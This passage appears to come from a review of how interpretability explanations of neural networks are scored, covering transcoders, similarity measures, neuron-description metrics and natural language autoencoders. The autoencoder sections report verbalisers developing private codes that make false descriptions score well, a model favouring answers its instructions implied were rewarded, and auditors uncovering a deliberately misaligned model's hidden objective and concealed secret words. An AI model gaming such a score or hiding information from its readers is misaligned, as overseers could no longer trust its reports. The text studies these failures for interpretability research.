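The cross-layer design may even reward a false account of the network's steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is tidier, but Ameisen and colleagues concede that it is unfaithful if the network really does pass the signal along step by step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the same failure in a small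 logical model with a known mechanism. The transcoder rewrote circuits with several successive steps as sums of one-step circuits, and its explanations still matched the model's behaviour. This is only a toy model, but the result makes the cross-layer design's higher replacement score weaker evidence of greater faithfulness.

### The same result by a different computation

Olah's toy model shows how a surrogate can go wrong within a single layer, where the sorting argument offers no protection. The network takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number:

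*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

Most inputs are random, with each number either 0 or somewhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder that Olah trained on such inputs recovered the network's units almost exactly. He then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of one point *p*, which has 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of the form

*p* × ReLU(λ *p* · *x* − *b*)

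where λ and *b* are learned numbers. This feature recognises *p* and outputs *p*, which happens to be the right answer. It has no counterpart in the network, which treats *p* like any other input. The transcoder has memorised a point that the network never memorised.

The penalty on active features causes this. The true mechanism needs three features to handle *p*, whereas a single memorised feature is enough. Olah found that such features form according to the product of how often the point recurs and how strongly training favours sparsity. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so these conditions are not unusual. However, real networks also memorise some passages, and in those cases a memorised feature would be correct.

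Suppose λ = 1, *b* = 2, and only the memorised feature is active near *p*. On *p* itself, the network and the surrogate both output 1, 1, 1 in the first three places. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network outputs 0.9, 1, 1, but the surrogate outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 because the sum *p* · *x* falls from 3 to 2.9. Comparing activations only on *p* shows no error, however many copies of *p* are included.

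### Matching derivatives

Olah proposes to train the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of rates at which each output changes as each input changes. At *p*, with the numbers above, the tables for the first three places are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
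| Network, output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surrogate, output 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate, output 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate, output 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the network, each output depends only on its own input. In the surrogate, every output depends on all three. The proposed penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables,

‖*J*(network) − *J*(surrogate)‖²

Computing the full tables for a large layer would take a lot of computation. Olah instead multiplies both tables by the same random vector and compares the results, which takes much less computation and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

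He also chooses derivatives because comparing weights directly makes little sense. Reordering a layer's units, or doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change what the layer does. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of contributions from the units active on a given input, and these changes leave it the same.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted the features for the first three places. Olah calls the work very preliminary and describes two difficulties. First, a surrogate might achieve a spurious match by learning features with large weights that are barely active, since these change its derivatives a lot while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Second, an exact match may be undesirable, because networks seem to spread many features over shared units. Part of the Jacobian would reflect this sharing, and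 an explanation should probably leave that part out. Someone would then have to decide how much mismatch to tolerate, which is again the problem of choosing a precision.

Derivative matching also compares responses to interventions rather than states. A derivative describes how a layer would respond to a tiny change in its input, so the penalty amounts to a very large number of tiny interventions, all close to training inputs. This is why it detects the memorised feature, and why larger changes could still expose differences.

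### Comparing geometries

All of the measures so far require a way to pair the numbers in an explanation with the numbers in the network. Neuroscientists face this problem when they compare a brain with an artificial network, since no neuron corresponds to any particular unit. Representational similarity analysis avoids it by comparing relations between inputs. Grujičić (2024) describes the procedure in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Researchers show the same pictures to both systems and record a pattern of activity for each picture. Within each system, they compute how much the patterns differ for every pair of pictures and put the results in a table. Then they measure how well the two tables correlate. If each system responds similarly to two faces but differently to a face and a house, the tables will resemble each other.

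The outcome depends on how one measures the difference between two patterns. Researchers often use correlation distance (1 minus the correlation), which ignores the overall level and scale of activity. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0 but a Euclidean, or straight-line, distance of about 3.7. Euclidean distance stays the same if one rotates all the patterns together, even though the rotation changes what each unit responds to.

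Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two sets of activations in one step. Let *X* and *Y* be tables with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. The linear version of the score is

‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ )

where the bars now mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other. It also gives even more weight to high-variance directions than variance explained does. In the two-number example, the explanation that lost the network's behaviour had a variance explained of 0.99, and its centred kernel alignment is 0.99995.

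Grujičić argues that choosing a measure means choosing between mechanisms. If a later stage of processing tells animals from objects partly by the overall amount of activity, Euclidean distance includes that property and correlation discards it. If the later stage uses only the relative pattern, correlation is the better measure. She gives a case in which the choice changed a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned a face-selective region of the human brain while people looked at faces turned to five angles. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view with the hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. The data favoured the first hypothesis under correlation, but the two did equally well under Euclidean distance.

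She adds that a shared geometry does not imply shared content. Image-recognition networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape, yet some of these networks match the geometry of the human visual cortex well. Things with similar shapes often have similar textures, so either property can produce the same geometry.

Researchers rarely check which measure is relevant to recognising objects, so Grujičić concludes that there is no basis for choosing between the mechanisms the measures pick out. She suggests testing many networks to see whether those that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, including on unusual pictures such as silhouettes. Altering the activity and observing the effect on recognition would be even better.

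Her paper argues against the main defence of the method, which Kieval (2022) gives in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*. He accepts that researchers make many simplifying choices. In one study of the visual cortex that he discusses, the division between faces and bodies almost disappeared when the researchers included 10,000 small regions of tissue instead of only the most responsive ones. But he argues that all scientific models are idealised. He thinks the method connects a network to the brain indirectly, through a simplified causal pattern that both share. Which simplifications are acceptable then depends on what the researchers want to know.

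Idealisation justifies leaving out details that make no difference, but it does not show that, for example, overall activity is such a detail. Euclidean distance counts overall activity, while correlation ignores it. The texture example is also a problem for Kieval, because the geometries match there even though the causal patterns differ. Grujičić's argument seems to me sound for brains, but easier to answer when the system being explained is an artificial network. One can then compute from the weights whether the next layer uses overall activity, or change the overall activity and look at the output. This provides the way to choose between the measures that she finds lacking, though it relies on weights and interventions rather than the similarity score.

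### When two networks share an interpretation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use similarity only to ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so they generate samples. They find the components outside a network's circuit and alter them, which should leave the algorithm alone, and treat each altered network as another implementation. In each round, they draw two variants of the first network and one of the second, and check whether the first two are at least as close to each other as to the third. Then they do the same with the roles reversed. Closeness here means how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's,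 and vice versa. If *r* is the average number of successful checks per round, from 0 to 2, then

congruity = 1 − |*r* − 1|

If the two networks' variants are indistinguishable, each check succeeds about half the time, so *r* and the congruity are both 1. If variants are always closer to other variants of the same network, *r* is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network decided whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. This is better evidence than most similarity scores have, because congruity separated the algorithms even though every network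 gave nearly the same outputs.

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in design and training data, either of which could make their activations less alike. Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why a few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores.

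They also prove bounds on the distance between two interpretations, meaning roughly how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified form,

( *d* − slack ) / ( *L* + 1 ) ≤ distance between interpretations ≤ *d* + spread + slack

Here *d* is the distance between the two networks' activations, and *L* limits how much the activations can change when the circuit changes a little. The slack accounts for differences in output and imperfections in the linear comparison, and it differs somewhat between the two sides. The spread measures how much implementations of the same interpretation can differ. A large *d* is therefore evidence that the interpretations differ, but a small *d* shows that they are close only if the spread is also small. Many dissimilar networks could implement an abstract explanation, so its spread is large and similar activations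 are only weak evidence that the interpretations are close.

The method compares networks, so one cannot use it directly to choose between two explanations of one network. Applying it to the equality network would require building one network that runs the pairwise explanation and another that runs the rival explanation, then checking which is congruent with the original. One would also have to decide which components lie outside each circuit before generating any variants, and for K3 and K4 that depends on the ablation.

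## Descriptions in words, scored by the activations they predict

To compare a description such as "this neuron fires on dogs" with an activation, researchers must first turn it into a numerical prediction. They use language models to do this in two ways. In simulation, a model reads the description and predicts how strongly one neuron or feature fires on each piece of a text. In reconstruction, a model reads a longer description and regenerates a whole activation vector.

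### Simulating one neuron

Simulation scoring comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to GPT-2. GPT-4 first sees some texts together with a neuron's activation on every token (a word or word fragment), and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on. A simulator, which sees the description but not the activations, then predicts the activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*:

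*E* [ (*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) ] / ( σ(*a*) σ(*s*) )

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages and σ is the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together. OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and called the descriptions imperfect.

Researchers now score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in the same way. Some fine-tune the model that writes the descriptions, generate several candidates for each feature and keep the one with the best score. If a certain kind of wrong description scores well, this procedure will tend to select it.

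Suppose that 10 of 1,000 texts mention dogs and 50 mention animals, the 10 included. A neuron fires on the dog texts, always equally strongly, and on nothing else. The description "animals" covers all 10 texts on which the neuron fires, so its recall is 1.0. But the neuron fires on only 10 of the 50 texts that the description covers, so its precision is 0.2. The correlation is

(1000 × 10 − 10 × 50) / √(10 × 990 × 50 × 950) ≈ 0.44

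The table also includes a description that is too narrow, "poodles", on the assumption that five of the dog texts mention them. Intersection over union is the number of texts that both match the description and cause firing, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| | "dogs" | "animals" | "poodles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
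| Intersection over union | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation, all texts | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Correlation, 10 firing texts and 10 others | 1.0 | usually 1.0 | 0.58 |

Recall gives "animals" the same score as the correct description, and precision does the same for "poodles". Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a description that predicts the neuron never fires would be right about 990 of the 1,000 texts and score 0.99, higher than "animals".

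The last row shows how the choice of texts can change the scores. Simulating a neuron on a large body of text takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues used a small sample, half of it texts with the highest activations and half random texts. In the example, only 40 of the 990 other texts mention animals. Ten random draws from them contain none in about two cases out of three. The activations predicted from "animals" then correlate perfectly with the neuron's, and "animals" scores higher than "poodles", although "poodles" scores higher on the full set. EleutherAI, a research group, describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall for a similar reason. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which a careless description would reduce to "stop".

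A tester can correct this by including near misses. On 10 texts about dogs and 10 about cats and horses, "animals" would predict the same activation for every text, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups. Having a model write the test texts from the description creates the opposite problem, because a description that is too narrow can look right. If the neuron fires on ten generated texts about poodles, "poodles" looks right because the test includes no other dogs.

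### Adding and removing labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turn these two kinds of error into tests of the scores. Both tests start from the correct labels, which mark the inputs that contain a neuron's concept. One test deletes each correct label with probability one half, to imitate a description that is too specific. The other adds wrong labels at random until the total roughly doubles, to imitate a description that is too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. They require a fall of more than 0.001 on over 90% of neurons, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

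Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of real neurons on which each one fell.

| Score | Correct labels removed | Wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
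| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Correlation, top and random texts | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on inputs without it. Deleting half the labels at random hardly changes the first average, and it changes the second little when the concept is rare. Adding labels never lowers recall, because the texts that were already labeled stay labeled. Correlation passes on uniformly drawn texts but fails on the sample that Bills and colleagues used.

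Most of the failures occur because neurons fire rarely. With idealised neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall changed noticeably when labels were added. As firing becomes rarer, the change in the failing scores shrinks towards zero. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders, whose features are trained to fire rarely.

Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons with a known concept, such as the output units of image classifiers, and checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, recall averaged 0.67, and correlation on top and random texts averaged 0.66. Ordinary correlation is therefore fairly close to a discriminating metric for the narrow question of when a neuron fires. However, passing the label tests is necessary but not sufficient. If all the dog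 texts came from one pet forum, "posts from the pet forum" could score as well as "dogs" on every measure in the table.

### Firing on a concept and using it

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the GPT-4 descriptions in two ways. They first checked whether a neuron fires on the strings its description picks out. For the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4's own assessment counted as well explained, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. These neurons did not fire on about a third of the strings their descriptions covered, and half of the strings that did activate them fell outside the descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures and the high simulation scores to the sampling of top texts.

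In a second, causal check, Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons to test whether they carry the described concept to the model's output, and found no evidence that they do. One possible reason is that the model spreads a concept over many neurons, so no single one matters much. A simulation score doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the output. In the equality network, for example, the description "K3 fires when *x*1 and *x*2 differ" has a correlation of 1, although the network doesn't need K3 to get the right answers.

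### Reconstructing the whole vector

Simulation needs a separate description for each neuron or feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead describe the entire activation vector at one layer and one token. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), people label the features of a sparse autoencoder after training, whereas in a natural language autoencoder English text replaces the code.

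The system has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*, a few paragraphs long. The reconstructor receives only *z* and outputs a vector *r*(*z*). Training minimises the mean squared error between *r*(*z*) and *h*.

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the training procedure rewards those with smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same descriptions.

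Nothing in this objective requires *z* to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on another model's summaries of the text so far, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled even as their scores rose. Training on the summaries alone usually brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

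A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the right activation, but a text can do that without describing the activation correctly, just as a serial number identifies an item without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) draws this distinction using a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system. Chalnev's descriptions retrieved the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers were still better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories.

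### Reversing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines what the reconstruction score implies about single claims. It starts from the observation that the objective scores two claims equally if they lead to the same reconstruction. If the reconstructor gives the same vector whether the text names one Korean king or another, naming the wrong king doesn't lower the score.

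To measure this, Dingeto rescales the cosine similarity so that 0 is the level for mismatched activations and 1 is perfect:

*q* = ( cos(*r*(*z*), *h*) − chance ) / ( 1 − chance )

He then changes a single claim to a false or different alternative, leaves the rest of the text unchanged and recomputes *q*. A claim counts as grounded if the score drops by more than a threshold. One language model he tried for these edits made valid ones only 68.4% of the time, mostly because it also rewrote neighbouring text, which inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. He used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

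On a published autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and between 1.6% and 4.2% were grounded at the other thresholds tested. The high score therefore doesn't support the individual claims, though the other 98% aren't necessarily false. The 2.1% figure is a lower bound, since a separate control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would still be under 10%.

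Rewriting the whole text showed where the score comes from.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the general meaning. Dingeto thinks many of the specifics are missing from the activation, because linear probes (classifiers fitted to the activations) could recover them only about a third as well as the general topic. In that case the verbaliser is guessing them, and the score doesn't penalise it for doing so.

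### Private codes

A second failure appeared in small models that Dingeto trained on artificial stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. He reads the activation between the object and the activity, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser described Mia at a market, carrying a mirror and going on to paint, and the description scored 0.94. Replacing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while replacing "Mia", the only correct detail of the four, lowered it by 0.01. The reconstruction depended on the three false words. This can happen if, for example, the verbaliser regularly writes "market" for stories set in forests and the reconstructor learns to map that word back to a forest. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

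Codes developed in all five runs of standard training, and the share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80. When the reconstructor was replaced with one that had never seen that verbaliser's output, grounding of the coded items fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while the true claims remained grounded. This indicates that the codes were specific to the original verbaliser and reconstructor, because a reconstructor that was merely weaker would have reduced grounding for both the coded items and the true claims.

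### Training the network to be describable

Dingeto first tried to improve the existing parts. Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims raised the reward, but only because the verbaliser restructured its sentences. Its claims did no better in a separate claim-by-claim audit. Training the network to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes had been able to read.

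His remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), adds simple linear predictors to the network during training. They have to read chosen facts from its activations, and the network learns to make this possible while it learns its normal task:

total loss = prediction loss + *w* × loss of the added predictors

In the artificial stories, newly fitted probes then recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and new verbalisers stated them correctly almost every time. No codes appeared in any of the five runs. The prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

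The results were weaker in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The verbaliser had to state which words from a chosen list had occurred recently, and 44% of the words it stated were correct, against 6% without RECAP. The gap between grounded and true claims narrowed from 0.42 to 0.33, so false wording still influenced the reconstruction. Probes did better, ranking a random true claim above a random false one with probability 0.965, against 0.823 without RECAP.

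Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with whichever false one lowers the reconstruction score least. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the ordinary probe performed at chance.

The protection covers only the facts chosen in advance. For other words, the RECAP probe did no better than the ordinary one. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the added predictors. Dingeto found that altering the activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so a fact could be readable from the activations without the model using it. RECAP also changes the network being described, so a true description of the more readable network does not make descriptions of the original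 any more reliable.

### What defenders of reconstruction answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective does not reward faithfulness, and they report that false claims are common and do not become rarer with training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes rather than details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. On texts where they could check, thematic claims and recurring claims were more often true.

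Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowers the score only slightly. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word choice or order. It is weaker evidence against a code in which "market" stands for "forest", because a French translation would still mention a market. But nobody has shown that such codes matter in the large published systems, and Dingeto's own audit of the Qwen system points to missing details instead.

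They also deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, removing a true claim hurts the reconstruction more than removing a false one. The trend is noisy, and they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims. The result is compatible with Dingeto's, because deleting a sentence about a Korean king removes the Korean theme along with the name, whereas swapping one king for another keeps the theme.

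Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get causal evidence by editing the descriptions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. In another case, the user had asked for an odd number, but the model had been giving even ones because its instructions implied a reward for them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more frequent.

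These experiments show that the reconstructor maps words to directions the model responds to. But the added vector depends only on the two texts, so adding it might work even if the original description were wrong about the activation. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction is a stricter test. In the rhyme example, this had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

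The strongest support for the method is that it helps uncover information about models and texts. An automated auditor using it could identify the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the training data. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method recovers most of the secret words that models had been trained to conceal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Some of the inferences may have come from the verbaliser itself, a possibility that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise. These successes still support the descriptions, because in each case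 the researchers checked the answer without using the reconstruction score.

Bazzani and Mossing's other results suggest that the score can rise while the descriptions become less useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems. Quoting the input can also raise the score without explaining anything. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, explained 64% of the variance.

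They reduced false claims by having another model check the descriptions and reward accurate statements. Using this reward throughout training mostly made the descriptions vague, so they limited it to the last 50 rounds, which improved accuracy with little loss elsewhere. The reward did not help with a test closer to the question of mechanism, in which a judge used the description to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method improved this result. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

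## Whether resemblance can settle what an explanation is about

Before researchers can score an explanation against a network, they have to decide which network it explains. They usually do this without thinking about it, by loading a particular file of weights. Philosophers of science have argued against the idea that a scientific model is about whatever it resembles, and their arguments apply with little change to the idea that an explanation is about whichever network it resembles.

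### The argument from cheap resemblance

Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, separate what makes a model represent its target from what makes it accurate. A shipbuilder who has no plans of an ocean liner might use an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel represents the liner, but badly. The argument that resemblance cannot make something a representation has three premises:

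1. Any two things are alike in some respect.
2. Everything is like itself, and if one thing is like another, the other is like it. Being about something does not generally work this way.
3. One explanation can resemble many networks equally.

It follows that likeness alone does not determine which network an explanation is about.

The point that everything resembles everything else in some respect goes back to Quine and Goodman. Nguyen and Frigg illustrate it with a mug and a dog that are both in East London. Goodman also pointed out that resemblance is symmetric whereas aboutness is not, since a portrait is about its sitter but the sitter is not about the portrait. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. He concluded that the trail does not represent Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and does not intend to draw him.

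Nguyen and Frigg think another problem is even more damaging. If a model could represent its target as having a feature only when both had that feature, no model could be wrong about its target.

### Two test cases

In the first case, one explanation fits two checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights from different points in training. Checkpoint 1 is the equality network. Checkpoint 2 is identical except that the output weights on K3 and K4 are −0.98 instead of −0.99. The output for "different relations" rises from 0.01 to 0.02, but all 16 answers stay the same, and the pairwise explanation matches both checkpoints perfectly.

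In the second case, a researcher writes an explanation for network A that fits network B better. Network A is the equality network with one faulty weight: *x*2 enters H1 with a weight of −0.5 instead of −1. When the first pair is (1, 1), H1 is 0.5 instead of 0, and A gives the wrong answer whatever the second pair is. The researcher overlooks the fault and proposes the pairwise explanation, which matches A on 12 of the 16 inputs. Network B is the same network without the fault, so the explanation matches it on all 16, but the researcher has never seen B. It is natural to say that the explanation is about A and gets four inputs wrong. If an explanation were about the network it resembles most, this one would be about B and contain no mistakes.

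The premise that any two things are alike in some way defeats only the very crude view that any shared feature is enough to make an explanation about something. On that view, the pairwise explanation would be about both checkpoints, about A and B, and about every chatbot. No faithfulness score counts arbitrary features, so none depends on this view.

The premise about logic matters more to the argument. The two checkpoints are more like each other than either is like the explanation, yet neither explains the other. Nothing resembles A as closely as A itself, so by resemblance alone A would be its own best explanation. Symmetry is the weaker half of this premise, because not every score is symmetric. The KL divergence changes when the two things compared are swapped, and Nguyen and Frigg note that the philosopher Michael Weisberg works with a notion of similarity that is not symmetric. Still,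 an asymmetric score gives a number in each direction, and the better number may be for the wrong direction. In the equality network, the activations predict the explanation's variable B1 perfectly, while B1 predicts the activations poorly.

The two checkpoints show that one explanation can resemble several networks equally. Adding detail can break the tie, since an explanation that specifies an output of 0.01 fits only checkpoint 1, but it would not help with two exact copies of the same file. A defender of resemblance could reply that the explanation is about both checkpoints. This is often a sensible reading, and Nguyen and Frigg allow that a model can represent a type of system, such as economies in general. But the score is the same whether the researcher means one checkpoint, both, or every network of this type. With A and B there is no tie, and the wrong network gets the better score.

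### Respects, weights and stipulation

Ronald Giere gave the best-known reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* summarises. He agrees that similarity means nothing until someone specifies the relevant respects and degrees. For example, the earth and moon are similar to a Newtonian model of two particles in their positions and velocities, and the degree is "very close". For the equality network, the respects could be the 16 answers and the degree exact agreement.

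Specifying the relevant respects excludes irrelevant similarities such as being in East London. The checkpoints still tie, because both agree with the explanation in every specified respect. With A and B, requiring exact agreement selects only B, and accepting 75% agreement admits both, so no threshold admits A without also admitting B. The choice of respects also needs its own justification, because choosing a measure of similarity can amount to choosing between mechanisms, as Grujičić argued about brains.

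Weisberg's account lets users decide how much each feature counts. It divides the features of the model and the target into attributes and mechanisms, and weighs what they share against what they do not. In simplified form,

similarity = *S* / ( *S* + *M* + *T* )

where *S* is the total weight of the shared features, *M* that of the features only the model has, and *T* that of the features only the target has. Suppose that only the answers count, all equally. The explanation shares 12 answers with A. It predicts four answers that A does not give, and A gives four that it does not predict, so the similarity is 12 / (12 + 4 + 4) = 0.6. For B it is 1. Changing the weights cannot put A ahead, because B shares every answer and every step that the explanation describes. Only a feature such as "is the network the researcher studied" could do so, and that is not a likeness.

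Kieval explains in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that, on Weisberg's account, the users of a model first adopt a "construal", which includes assigning parts of the model to parts of the target. They compare the two only after that, so Weisberg does not expect the weights to settle what the model is about.

Giere's later work explicitly includes the user, an agent who intends to use a model to represent some part of the world for some purpose. Nguyen and Frigg turn this into a rule that a model represents a target if and only if a user proposes that the two resemble each other. Their actual resemblance then determines how accurate the model is. Under this rule, the ant's trail doesn't represent Churchill, because nobody has proposed that it resembles him. The researcher's explanation is about A, and its accuracy on A's answers is 75%. The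 tie between the checkpoints doesn't matter, because the researcher can specify which one the explanation is about by naming the file.

Nguyen and Frigg think this works fairly well, but they have reservations. Anyone who proposes that *x* resembles *y* also seems committed to *y* resembling *x*, so the proposal doesn't fully explain why *x* represents *y* and not the reverse. They also deny that accuracy is always a matter of resemblance. The London Underground map uses light blue for the Victoria line by convention, although the line itself is not light blue. A model ship at a scale of 1:100 has to move at a tenth of the full-sized ship's speed to make the same pattern of waves, so a score that compared the speeds directly would penalise the correct set-up.

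Explanations of networks have the same feature. B1 is 1 when H1 and H2 are both 0, so the user has to supply an alignment map as well as a target. If the choice of map is unrestricted, then under fairly general assumptions there is provably some map that fits any given algorithm to a network.

### What naming a network leaves open

Naming a file of weights settles which network an explanation is about, but not the mechanism, behaviour, level of detail or set of inputs, which are also part of the target. The equality network is an example of how much can remain undecided after the weights are named.

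The pairwise explanation is true of all 16 binary inputs. If the inputs can also be fractions, one possible input is (1, 0, 0.001, 0). Both pairs are unequal, so the explanation predicts "same relation", but the network computes 0.999 − 0.99 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.008, which means "different relations". Whether this counts against the explanation depends on which inputs its author meant it to cover, and the weights don't determine that.

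The inputs also affect which units belong to the mechanism. On binary inputs, the network gives the right answers without K3 and K4. On (1, 0, 0.5, 0), where both pairs are again unequal, the full network gives the correct answer, "same", but without K3 and K4 its output is 0.5, which means "different". Two researchers studying the same weights can therefore disagree about whether K3 and K4 matter and both be right about the inputs they have in mind.

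The level of detail is just as open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries out the procedure. "It decides whether two pairs have the same relation" is an explanation at the computational level, the pairwise explanation is at the algorithmic level, and the table of weighted sums is close to the implementation level. All three are true of the same weights, so they are compatible. But a score that measures how well an explanation reconstructs every activation will be higher for the table than for the other two.

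The user can stipulate all of this too, but a researcher who chooses the inputs after seeing the score can set aside every failure as outside the target. With A, leaving out the four inputs that begin with (1, 1) would raise the agreement from 75% to 100% and hide the fault.

### Being able to misrepresent

Fixing the target in advance makes it possible for an explanation to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take over a similar requirement, from Harding (2023), for the activations inside a network. Harding asks when a pattern of activation represents a property of the input, and sets three conditions:

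- Information: one can read the property from the activations.
- Use: removing this information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: copying activations that carry the property into a run on an input without it makes the network more likely to treat that input as having it.

The last condition involves an interchange intervention. Given (1, 0, 0, 0), the equality network correctly outputs "different". Setting H1 and H2 to their values on an input whose first pair is equal changes the output to "same". The network now treats the unequal first pair as equal, so these units can misrepresent the pair.

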